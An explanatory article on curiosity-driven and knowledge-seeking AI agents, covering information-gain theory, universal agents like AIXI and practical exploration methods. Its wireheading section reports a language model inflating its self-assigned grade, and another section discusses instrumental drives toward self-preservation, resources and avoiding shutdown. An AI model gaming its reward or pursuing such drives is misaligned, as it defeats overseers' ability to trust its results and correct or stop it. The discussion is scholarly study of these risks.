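# Knowledge-seeking and curiosity-driven agents and their instrumental drives

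## What does it mean to reward an agent for learning?

A knowledge-seeking agent, or more loosely a curiosity-driven one, is an artificial agent that earns reward for learning about its surroundings. The idea comes from statistics, where it was first used to choose experiments, and from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward. Most reinforcement learning rewards a program for a task that a person has picked, such as winning a game. A curious agent either has no such task or has an additional reward, which it computes from its own predictions. Engineers use such rewards to make programs explore. Theorists study agents whose only aim is to learn, partly to answer two questions in AI safety: whether such an agent would avoid deceiving itself, and what it would do to its surroundings to learn more.

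### An agent and a box

An agent is usually modeled as choosing actions in an environment, which is everything outside the agent. After each action, the environment returns an observation and often a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far, and the agent looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over its planning horizon, the stretch of future it takes into account. *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) uses a common variant in which rewards count for less the later they arrive, so the horizon has no sharp cutoff. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own learning or predictions, while an external reward comes from a task or a person.

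Suppose a closed box holds either a fair coin or a coin with heads on both sides. The agent can shake the box and see which face comes up. Each coin corresponds to a possible environment, and the agent starts by giving each environment a probability of 1/2. These starting probabilities are its prior. It expects heads with probability 3/4, since the two-headed coin always gives heads and the fair one gives heads half the time. If it sees heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the two-headed coin to 2/3. If it sees tails, the coin must be fair. The updated probabilities are its posterior.

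Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. Its unit here is the bit, which is the uncertainty of an even choice between two options. The agent begins with 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. Seeing heads leaves it with 0.92 bits, and seeing tails leaves it with none. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence of the posterior from the prior is the average of log₂(posterior/prior) over the possible environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Heads moves the agent's beliefs by 0.08 bits and tails by 1 bit.

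That movement is the information gain. Its definition varies slightly between papers. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealised agents, uses the drop in entropy from prior to posterior, while *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), on exploration in noisy environments, uses the KL divergence. The two measures are equal when the agent starts with even odds, but otherwise they can differ a good deal on a single observation. An agent that is 90% sure of the two-headed coin and then sees tails gains 3.3 bits on the KL measure but loses only 0.47 bits of entropy. Averaged over what the agent might see, the two measures are always equal, and in this case both give 0.19 bits. An agent has to choose its action before it knows the result, so the choice of definition does not change what it does.

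*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey with experiments, notes that expected information gain equals the average KL divergence between each candidate environment's predictions and the agent's blended prediction, weighted by the candidate's probability. An agent that maximises expected information gain therefore looks for observations about which its hypotheses disagree.

### Three rewards for learning

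Researchers have meant at least three things by rewarding an agent for learning, and information gain is only one of them.

Prediction-error reward is higher the worse the agent predicted its next observation. One measure of this error is surprise, the −log₂ of the probability the agent assigned to that observation. An observation to which it assigned a probability of one in four earns 2 bits.

Learning progress is the rate at which the agent gets better at making predictions or compressing past data. The measure is the difference between two scores on the same data, one for the agent's model before an observation and one for its model afterward.

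The rewards part company as soon as the agent has a choice. Put a second coin on the table beside the box, one that the agent already knows to be fair, and let it toss either. The rewards in bits for the first toss are these:

| Toss | Prediction-error reward | Information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the box, heads | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Coin in the box, tails | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
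| Coin in the box, average | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Coin on the table | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error picks the coin on the table. It has nothing left to learn about that coin, but it can't predict a fair toss, so the reward never runs out. This is the simplest form of the noisy-TV problem, in which a curious agent fixates on randomness that it can never learn to predict. Agents rewarded for information gain or learning progress toss the coin in the box, and after a single tail neither coin gives them any more reward.

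Information gain and learning progress rank the tosses alike here because the agent is an ideal Bayesian with exactly the right two hypotheses. Real learners are slower. A neural network that adjusts its estimate of the odds a little after each toss might keep improving, and so keep earning learning progress, for hundreds of tosses after the tail that settled the question for the Bayesian. A learner can also miss a pattern entirely. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of the digits of π, which a short program can produce but which look random to a learner that only collects statistics on recent digits. Such a learner makes no progress, so it earns no reward from the digits. Schmidhuber treats information gain as essentially one more measure of learning progress. The two still seem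 worth distinguishing, since information gain depends on a list of hypotheses and a prior, while learning progress depends on how a particular learner learns.

### From experiments to curious machines

Information gain is the oldest of these ideas. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley built on Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure how much information an experiment provides, given what the experimenter believed beforehand. He applied the measure to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020), a paper on artificial agents, cites him for the advice that an agent should choose the actions with the highest expected information gain.

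Present-day machine curiosity owes most to Schmidhuber. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) describes a system with a controller, which picks actions, and a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond. Schmidhuber rewarded the controller whenever the world model made a wrong prediction. This was supposed to produce boredom without further design, because as the model got better at predicting a familiar situation, its errors and the reward would shrink, and the controller would move on.

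Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) points out that in a partly random world, the earlier controller would settle on whatever was inherently unpredictable. The paper defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". Its new system had an extra network that estimated how reliable the world model's predictions were, and the reward was the change in that estimate. Schmidhuber tested the system in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly regular. The model's error on the regular part fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

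Storck and colleagues then combined the two lines of work by using information gain as the reward in reinforcement learning. Their agent counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and it was rewarded according to how much each new count changed its estimated probabilities. In their small test world, nine states behaved predictably, while in the tenth every action led to a random state. The agent learned to go quickly to the tenth. This differs from the noisy-TV problem because the agent did not know the odds in that state and had to estimate them. The reward for an action shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of times the agent had tried it.

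In the small world, random exploration had the better model for the first several thousand steps, while the curious agent was still finding out where there was anything to learn. In a world of 100 states, the curious agent took 26 million steps to bring its estimate of the environment's entropy within half a percent of the true value, while random exploration took 1.6 billion. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) groups this agent with the knowledge-seeking agents that Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined in 2013. Those are idealised Bayesian agents whose only aim is to learn which environment they are in.

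### Knowledge as an end and as a means

An agent can have a reason to learn without being curious. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent which maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes, never expects to do worse by making an observation before it chooses, provided the observation uses no time or other resources. It expects to do better unless the same choice would be best after every possible result.

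Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had all reached related results earlier, as *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts. "Free" has to mean that the agent gives up nothing, including time and other opportunities. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem can fail even then, for instance when an agent cannot tell exactly what it has observed. These exceptions do not affect the ordinary case.

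Suppose the agent is offered an even-money bet on which coin is in the box. Without a toss, either side of the bet is worth nothing on average. With one free toss, the agent can bet on the two-headed coin after heads and be right two times in three, or bet on the fair coin after tails and be right every time. Its average winnings are then half the stake. If there is no bet, the toss is worthless to an agent that cares only about money, because no decision depends on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes this point about formal models of the value of information, and adds that such models assume that knowledge has no value for its own sake. A knowledge-seeking agent does value knowledge for its own sake, so if it is rewarded for information gain, the toss is worth 0.31 bits whether or not anyone offers a bet.

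An agent can be made to seek knowledge by changing only its utility function, the rule for scoring outcomes. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports that its knowledge-seeking agents differ from the ordinary Bayesian agent in no other way. The statistician José Bernardo showed in 1979 that choosing experiments for their expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility. An agent with a task must divide its time between exploring and using what it already knows, and Storck and colleagues warned that curiosity can "kill the cat", or at least reduce the agent's reward. A pure knowledge-seeker does not face this trade-off, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes, because exploring is all it has to do.

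### Wireheading and instrumental drives

Wireheading means obtaining reward by tampering with how it is produced or measured, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The term goes back to 1954 experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats it as one kind of reward hacking, which means exploiting a badly specified reward. In the paper's demonstration, a small language model wrote summaries and graded them itself. When the grade served as the reward, it climbed to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. A model rewarded by an outside measure reached a quality of about 0.20.

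The option to tamper with a reward can ruin an agent's training even when tampering isn't the best policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, with an added reward for relieving simulated needs, including a need for unfamiliar views. When the agents also had an action that reset the needs, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without that action. The reward from the needs had a fixed ceiling, and in every layout that Metoyer checked, solving the task earned more than any amount of resetting could. The trained policies stayed close to random, so this was more a failure to learn than a settled preference for resetting. A proof about what an ideal agent would do may therefore be of little use in predicting what a trained agent will do.

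An instrumental drive is a tendency to pursue something, such as survival or resources, because it helps the agent achieve its final goals. Stephen Omohundro described such "basic drives" in 2008, and Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and he remarks that people file tax returns for instrumental reasons without any drive to do so. Information often appears on such lists too, including the one in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), which also describes recent philosophical doubts about how far the thesis extends to power.

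Wireheading looks unrewarding for an agent that is rewarded only for learning. Suppose the agent could slide a photograph of a head in front of the camera that watches the coin. This would benefit an agent rewarded for each head it sees, but not one rewarded for information gain, because the photograph shows a head whichever coin is in the box. The posterior equals the prior, so the gain is zero. This holds only if the agent knows that the photograph is a photograph. The type of learning reward also matters, since an agent rewarded for prediction error could point the camera at a screen of random dots and collect reward indefinitely. The outcome is less obvious with a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

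Instrumental drives are harder to dismiss. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 times in 100 takes tens of thousands of tosses, and throughout them the agent needs a working camera, power and nobody to switch it off. In the box these needs end fairly soon, because the agent has only one bit of uncertainty to remove, but the wider world has far more to learn about. In *Artificial Agency Program*, a research agenda that does not yet report experiments, Csaky (2026) argues that curiosity creates pressure to expand an agent's capabilities. On this view, if an agent's senses, means of acting, memory or computing power limit its learning, it should prefer to loosen whichever limit matters most, taking into account the resources required. Bostrom makes a similar argument about a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π, which would have reason to acquire resources without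 limit and to remove threats to itself.

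## What is a universal knowledge-seeking agent, and what has been proved about it?

A universal agent has infinitely many hypotheses about its world, one for every environment that a computer program could simulate, whereas the agent with the coin in the box had two. The theory starts from AIXI, an idealised reward-seeking agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Universal knowledge-seeking agents learn and plan as AIXI does, but they pursue knowledge instead of reward.

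### AIXI

A possible environment, ν, is a rule that assigns a probability to each observation the agent might receive after any history of actions and observations. AIXI gives every computable ν a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Simpler environments therefore get more prior weight. For example, one that needs a 100-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 110 bits.

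AIXI's prediction, written ξ, is the weighted average of what all these environments predict. After each observation, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the environments that predicted it well. To choose an action, AIXI evaluates every possible plan up to its horizon and takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out this procedure, but *AIXIjs* explains that the purpose is to ask what rational behaviour would look like if computation weren't an issue.

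AIXI learns the consequences of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it doesn't take. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth. But the agent may underrate a better policy and so never try it. Suppose a reward-seeking agent starts out 99% sure that every neighbouring square is a deadly trap. It stays where it is, so it never finds out that the squares are safe.

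Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, made the more basic objection that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because somebody, a "teacher" in his terms, has to choose its rewards. He proposed an agent that needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world completely. He placed it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which predicts with the same kind of prior but takes no actions.

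### Two ways to score knowledge

Orseau proposed the entropy-seeking agent in 2011, which looks for observations it considers improbable. The information-seeking agent followed in 2013. Both choose the policy with the highest value and differ only in how they calculate that value.

Let h be the history so far, π the policy under consideration, and e a complete sequence of observations from now until the horizon. Write ν(e) for the probability of that sequence in environment ν if the agent follows π after h, and ξ(e) for the probability that the agent's mixture assigns to it. The weight w(ν | h) is the posterior probability of ν. The entropy-seeking value of π is

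V_Ent(π) = Σₑ ξ(e) · log₂(1/ξ(e)),

where Σₑ means a sum over all possible sequences. This is the average surprise that the agent expects. The information-seeking value is

V_IG(π) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Σₑ ν(e) · log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e)).

This is the expected information gain, written as the average KL divergence between each environment's predictions and the mixture's.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows exactly how the agents differ:

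V_Ent(π) = V_IG(π) + Σ_ν w(ν | h) · H_ν(π).

Here H_ν(π) is the entropy of the observations within ν, which is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew it was in ν. When the environments are deterministic, each ν gives probability 1 to a single sequence of observations, so H_ν(π) is zero and the two values are equal. All surprise then comes from ignorance, so an agent that seeks surprise also seeks knowledge. In a noisy environment, the entropy-seeking agent is also rewarded for the noise.

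Some programs in a universal mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example in which this misleads an entropy-seeking agent. One action shows a 0 in the first of two environments and a 1 in the second, but nine times in ten the environment ends before showing anything. The other action shows a 0 in both environments, and the environment ends before showing it only half the time. If the agent considers the two environments equally likely, the informative action scores 0.43 bits and the useless one 0.5 bits, so the agent picks the useless one. Leike and Hutter fix this by rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the informative action 1 bit and the useless one 0.

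### Two levers

Suppose an agent faces two levers. Lever A shows a bit, 0 or 1, that somebody fixed in advance, and it shows the same bit on every pull. Lever B tosses four fair coins afresh each time. The agent knows all of this except the value of the bit, so it has two hypotheses, each with a probability of 1/2. The expected rewards for the next pull are these:

| Next pull | Entropy-seeking agent | Information-seeking agent |
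|---|---|---|
| Lever A, first time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Lever A, after that | 0 | 0 |
| Lever B, any time | 4 bits | 0 |

The entropy-seeking agent always pulls lever B. Four coins can land in 16 equally likely ways, so every pull of B brings 4 bits of surprise, while even the first pull of A would bring only 1 bit. After a hundred pulls, the agent has collected 400 bits of surprise and still doesn't know what lever A shows.

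The information-seeking agent pulls A once and gains 1 bit. After that, it has nothing more to gain from either lever, so the theory gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. It might pull B a few times before pulling A, because without discounting it loses nothing by waiting if it pulls A before its horizon. If the horizon moved forward with every step, it could put off pulling A forever. Discounting later gains removes this problem.

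If lever B showed a stored four-bit number instead of fresh coin tosses, the world would be deterministic and the agents would behave alike. Each could collect 4 bits from B and 1 from A, and would then have nothing left to learn.

The information-seeking agent ignores the coins only because it is certain that they are fair. If it thought there was a 1% chance that B always shows four heads, its first pull of B would be worth about 0.04 bits. It would still pull A first, but B would then be worth trying. A universal agent is always uncertain in this way, because its hypotheses include worlds in which random-looking coins follow a hidden rule. It should therefore examine noise for a while before losing interest.

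In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau acknowledged that his first agent works only in deterministic environments and might otherwise stare at a detuned television for ever. He expected the newer agent to avoid spending too long on any one source of information. It might leave a source to explore elsewhere and return later.

### The noise tile

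John Aslanides implemented the lever problem in a gridworld, a simulated map of squares, for *AIXIjs*. An agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it normally sees only which adjacent squares are walls. It considers only a limited set of possible maps instead of every computable world, and it plans by sampling possible futures because it can't work through them all.

Next to the agent's starting position, Aslanides put a tile that produced random observations. He drew them from a range so large that each was less probable than anything the agent expected to see by exploring. The entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched the tile. So did the Square agent, a variant whose reward for an observation is minus the probability it had assigned to that observation. (In the lever example, the Square agent would receive −1/16 for each pull of B and −1/2 for its first pull of A, so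 it would also choose B.) The information-seeking agent explored the map normally.

Aslanides designed the map to defeat the entropy-seeking agents, and the result follows from their formulas, so the trial is more an illustration than a test. It does show that the difference persists when the agents plan only approximately. If the noise is weak, an entropy-seeking agent will leave the tile while it expects greater surprises elsewhere, and return once those run out. Curious agents built from neural networks can also get stuck on noise.

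### How much can there be to learn?

With the levers, the information-seeking agent could gain only 1 bit, which was exactly its uncertainty at the start. The same limit holds in general. Because the expected gain at each step is an expected fall in entropy, the intermediate entropies cancel over the agent's life, which leaves

total expected gain = entropy of the prior − expected entropy of the final posterior.

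Entropy is never negative, so the total can't exceed the entropy of the prior, no matter how long the agent lives or how well it chooses. This limit applies to the average over everything the agent thinks might happen. A single run can exceed it, as it did for the agent that was 90% sure of the two-headed coin and then saw tails.

The standard universal prior sets no such limit, because its entropy is infinite. For every n, there is a world in which a light comes on at step n and at no other time. A program for this world has to specify n, which it can do in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, using a code that marks its own end. The world's prior weight is therefore at least about 1/(n(log₂ n)²). Its contribution to the entropy is this weight multiplied by roughly log₂ n bits, or 1/(n log₂ n) up to a constant factor. Worlds with shorter programs contribute more. The sum of these terms grows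 without limit, but very slowly. The terms up to n = 10¹⁰⁰ add up to about 4.3.

Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, change the prior weight to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), where ε is a small positive number, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. This penalises long programs slightly more, enough to make the entropy finite. Leike and Hutter keep the standard weights and give the agent a finite lifetime. That also limits the total the agent can gain. For example, an agent that can receive only 16 different observations can gain at most 4 bits per step on average. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* mentions discounting as another solution.

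The choice of prior also affects how much the agent expects to learn. An agent whose prior has finite entropy expects to run out of things to learn. An agent with the standard prior and no limit on its lifetime can expect to gain any amount of information if it continues for long enough. Even then, it cannot keep learning indefinitely from any single computable world. If the true world has a 1,000-bit program, the agent's total surprise exceeds that of an agent that knew the world from the start by at most 1,000 bits on average.

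### What the theorems establish

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced the information-seeking agent and proved that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. They also showed that it doesn't count noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. Their toy experiments agreed with the theory.

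AIXI can fail to predict the results of actions it hasn't tried. Cohen and colleagues later used the same kind of reasoning for Inq, a reward-seeking agent that borrows the knowledge-seeking agent's style of exploration. Their proof relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain. The expected gain from even the most informative plan must therefore shrink toward zero, and so must the expected gain from every other plan.

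Because the expected gain averages each environment's disagreement with the mixture, any environment that still has substantial weight must by then nearly agree with the mixture. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the true environment's posterior weight never approaches zero. The mixture's predictions must therefore approach the truth for every plan of a given length, including plans the agent never carries out.

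This knowledge covers what could happen from the agent's current situation onward. It need not include what would have happened under options the agent no longer has. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the agent may take to learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* suggests that guarantees about how soon an agent will perform well are probably impossible for classes of environments this large.

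Leike and Hutter report a related guarantee that, in deterministic computable environments, both knowledge-seeking agents are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of what they do approaches the best value still available to them. Orseau proved a result of this kind in 2011 for certain choices of horizon. The guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the best value still available may be very low. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that destroys itself on its first step, and gets no reward whatever it does afterward, also counts as asymptotically optimal.

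In an interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau contrasted his information-seeking agent with one whose only goal is to predict its future well. The predicting agent might jump into a trap where every action leads to the same observation, because its predictions would then be perfect. The information-seeking agent gains nothing by jumping in, since it would learn nothing there.

The agent can avoid only traps that it suspects, and it weighs them solely by the information it would lose, so it is cautious only while it has something else to learn. Suppose the machine with levers A and B has a third lever, C, and the agent thinks there is one chance in ten that C is wired to jam the machine for good. Finding out is worth 0.47 bits. If the agent pulls A first and then C, it expects to gain 1.47 bits. If it pulls C first, it expects 1.37 bits, because a jam would stop it from learning about A. It therefore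 starts with A and then pulls C, since a jam would no longer keep it from learning anything else. An information-seeking agent surrounded by squares that it was 99% sure were traps would also take a step, because staying put would teach it nothing and the step would be worth at least 0.08 bits.

The theorems also assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, with a prior probability above zero. Otherwise, Orseau and colleagues allow any prior over any countable class of environments, subject to the conditions that keep the values finite. The class of all computable environments is broad, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* argues that it probably includes our universe, since current physical theories are computable and a finite region with finite energy holds only a finite amount of information. The assumption that the agent can calculate ξ and plan perfectly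 is much less plausible.

### Computability

No computer can calculate ξ exactly, because doing so would require knowing what every possible program will eventually do. Leike and Hutter studied how far from computable the knowledge-seeking agents are. They regard an ideal agent as useless unless it is at least limit computable. An agent is limit computable if an ordinary program can produce guesses that approach the right answer, even if nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are.

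Both knowledge-seeking agents pass this test if they have a finite lifetime and needn't be perfect. Leike and Hutter proved that for any margin of error, however small, there is a limit-computable policy whose value falls within that margin of the best. For exactly optimal policies, their proof puts the difficulty one level higher. A computer could approach such a policy if it also had an oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The difficulty is that if the estimated values of two actions keep getting closer, no finite number of estimates can show whether they are equal or one is slightly better. An agent that accepts a small error can pick either. Leike and Hutter expected exact optimality to require the higher level but left the question open.

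Limit computability doesn't guarantee that the guesses become useful in any reasonable time. A practical program must give up some generality. Aslanides, for example, limited his agents to a small set of maps. Reward-seeking agents face a similar restriction. Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

Orseau told Muehlhauser that the usual framework is "dualist", because the process that chooses the agent's actions lies outside the environment, whereas a real program would run on a computer inside it. An ideal universal agent is also not computable, so a world that contains a second one can fall outside the first one's hypotheses. The 2013 theorems therefore don't cover a knowledge-seeking agent that shares its world with others like itself, or one that can learn about, and alter, the hardware it runs on. More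 recently, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory of AIXI to agents that are part of their world, with the aim of covering several agents that learn together.

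## How do working systems reward curiosity, and why do some get stuck on noise?

No real program can do the ideal agents' calculations, so working systems train one or more neural networks to predict what the agent will observe. The system computes an intrinsic reward from the networks' errors, their disagreements or the changes in them. These quantities stand in for the theory's surprise, information gain and learning progress, and the choice among them largely determines how the agent responds to noise.

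In the formulas below, x is what the agent observes before taking action a, x′ is what it observes afterward, and r is the intrinsic reward. The expression ‖u − v‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, u and v.

### Rewarding prediction error

Schmidhuber's first curious agent earned reward for wrong predictions, but this approach causes problems with camera images. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent could never predict where each leaf would go, so it would stay curious about the leaves even though they make no difference to it.

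Their solution was to predict a summary of the image instead of its pixels. They trained a network to look at x and x′ and guess which action the agent had taken in between. To do this, the network boils each image down to a list of numbers, called features and written φ(x), and it has no reason to keep anything in them that is unrelated to the agent's actions. These are known as inverse-dynamics features. A second network, the forward model f, predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The reward is the forward model's error,

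r = (η/2) · ‖f(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)‖²,

where η sets the scale.

Squared error is a form of surprise. If the model's prediction is treated as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, the surprise is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. This method therefore approximates the reward of the entropy-seeking agent, not the information-seeking one. The features limit the surprise to things the agent's actions affect.

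Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took a different approach and gave the agent a prediction problem that contained no randomness. They set the weights of a network g at random and never changed them. A second network, ĝ, learned to reproduce g's output on the images the agent had seen. The reward is

r = ‖ĝ(x′) − g(x′)‖²,

which tends to be high for unfamiliar images and to fall as similar ones accumulate. It works like a soft count of how often the agent has seen something. Burda and colleagues relate it to the uncertainty that a Bayesian would have after limited data, which is closer to information gain than raw error is. But the uncertainty concerns an arbitrary function of the image, and the agent may learn nothing about its world by reducing it.

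Random network distillation did well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The best earlier methods without demonstrations or special access to the game's internal state had found about half the rooms on the first level. An agent rewarded only by random network distillation consistently found more than half. When agents were also rewarded for the game's score, the best one often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

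### Approximating information gain

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, had already tried to compute information gain more directly. They used a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The agent's beliefs about its world are then a distribution q over the weights, and the reward is

r = KL(q after seeing x′ ‖ q before).

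This is the same information gain as in the theory, except that the hypotheses are possible weight settings of one network instead of all computable worlds. If an observation shifts one weight's average by one standard deviation and leaves its spread unchanged, the agent gains 0.72 bits. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a large network, so Houthooft and colleagues approximated it with an independent bell curve for each weight and looked for the curves that fit it most closely.

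They also found a link to learning progress. If the fit is perfect, the network's improvement at compressing past data equals the same KL divergence with its two distributions swapped. The two versions performed about equally well in their experiments, which supports Schmidhuber's view that information gain and learning progress are closely related. The method beat undirected exploration on simulated control tasks with rare rewards, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* notes that methods of this kind need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

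A cheaper way to estimate what an agent doesn't know is to train several models and see where they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. Their reward is the variance of the predictions,

r = average over i of ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²,

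where f̄ is the average prediction. The models agree where they have had plenty of data and differ where they have had little. Since x′ does not appear in the formula, the agent can work out the reward for an action before taking it.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with objects that were not used in training. The arm touched an object in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error. This comparison makes disagreement look somewhat better than it should, because the two trained arms also used different learning algorithms.

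*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) showed that disagreement between the models in an ensemble approximates information gain. As with the ideal agents, information gain is the total uncertainty minus the part that comes from noise. Every model in the ensemble assumes the same fixed amount of noise, so that part is constant, and the information gain depends only on how far apart the models' predictions are.

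Plan2Explore simulates sequences of actions in a learned world model and trains itself to seek states where an ensemble of predictive models will disagree. On 20 simulated control tasks, it explored without any task reward, then learned each task from the data it had collected. It almost matched an agent that had received the task reward throughout.

Because it assumes fixed noise, the ensemble can miss things an agent could learn. Sekar and colleagues note that it measures only information about the average outcome. Suppose one of two dials flickers between 49 and 51 and the other between 0 and 100, and the agent doesn't know which is which. An ideal information-seeking agent would look at a dial to find out. The ensemble would predict an average of 50 for both dials, so it would give the agent no reward for looking.

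Learning progress, in its simplest form, is

r = e(before) − e(after),

where e is the model's error on x′ before and after it trains on that observation. Csaky proposes a version that covers a longer stretch of experience. It compares the errors of two successive versions of the model on the same stretch, then subtracts the costs of sensing, acting, computing and remembering. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 now do so, at least in small environments.

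### Fifty-four environments without a goal

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the largest early test of pure curiosity, used prediction error as the reward. The researchers trained agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of *Pong* and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received neither the game's score nor any signal that a game had ended. The researchers looked at the score only afterward, to see what curiosity alone had achieved.

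"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared four ways of representing the image the agent sees: raw pixels, the features of a network with fixed random weights, features trained to reconstruct the image, and inverse-dynamics features. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. The agent scored higher than one acting at random in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the games, a small advantage for features that need training.

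A curious agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* in a larger run with 2,048 copies of the game in parallel. Two curious agents playing *Pong* against each other rallied for so long that the game software malfunctioned.

These results are striking for agents that had no goal, although a random agent is easy to beat and the percentages don't show the size of the margin. In some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often matches the score because people design games to lead players from one new thing to the next. In *Breakout*, for example, hitting more bricks leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. A curious agent has no particular reason to score well if the score has little to do with novelty or the agent explores inefficiently. The results are therefore better evidence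 of how people design games than of what a curious agent would do in a world nobody had designed for it.

### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues did not see agents get stuck on noise in these games, so they built a maze to provoke it. The maze had nine rooms, with a reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained only on that reward never found it, but agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel.

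Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features, though some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently after long enough training. Unlike a purely curious agent, these agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, which could draw them away from the noise.

Inverse-dynamics features should in principle remove noise that the agent doesn't affect, such as leaves moving in a breeze. But the agent caused this noise by pressing a button, and each new picture is evidence that it did so. Keeping the picture in the features can therefore help the network guess the agent's action, but the forward model then has to predict the picture.

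An agent's prediction error never reaches zero if it watches a screen that shows a new random number at each look, drawn from a bell curve with variance 1. If the agent knows the spread of the curve but not its centre, its best prediction after n looks is the average so far, and its expected squared error on the next number is 1 + 1/n. This falls from 1.1 after ten looks to 1.01 after a hundred, but never below 1. A reward for prediction error is therefore almost as large at the thousandth look as at the tenth.

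Information gain, by contrast, shrinks with each look because the agent can learn only where the centre lies. If it began with no information about the centre, then after n looks the next one provides ½ · log₂(1 + 1/n) bits, which is 0.07 bits after ten looks, 0.007 after a hundred and 0.00007 after ten thousand. The variance within an ensemble also shrinks, roughly as 1/n, because every model's prediction approaches the same average, even though the screen remains just as unpredictable.

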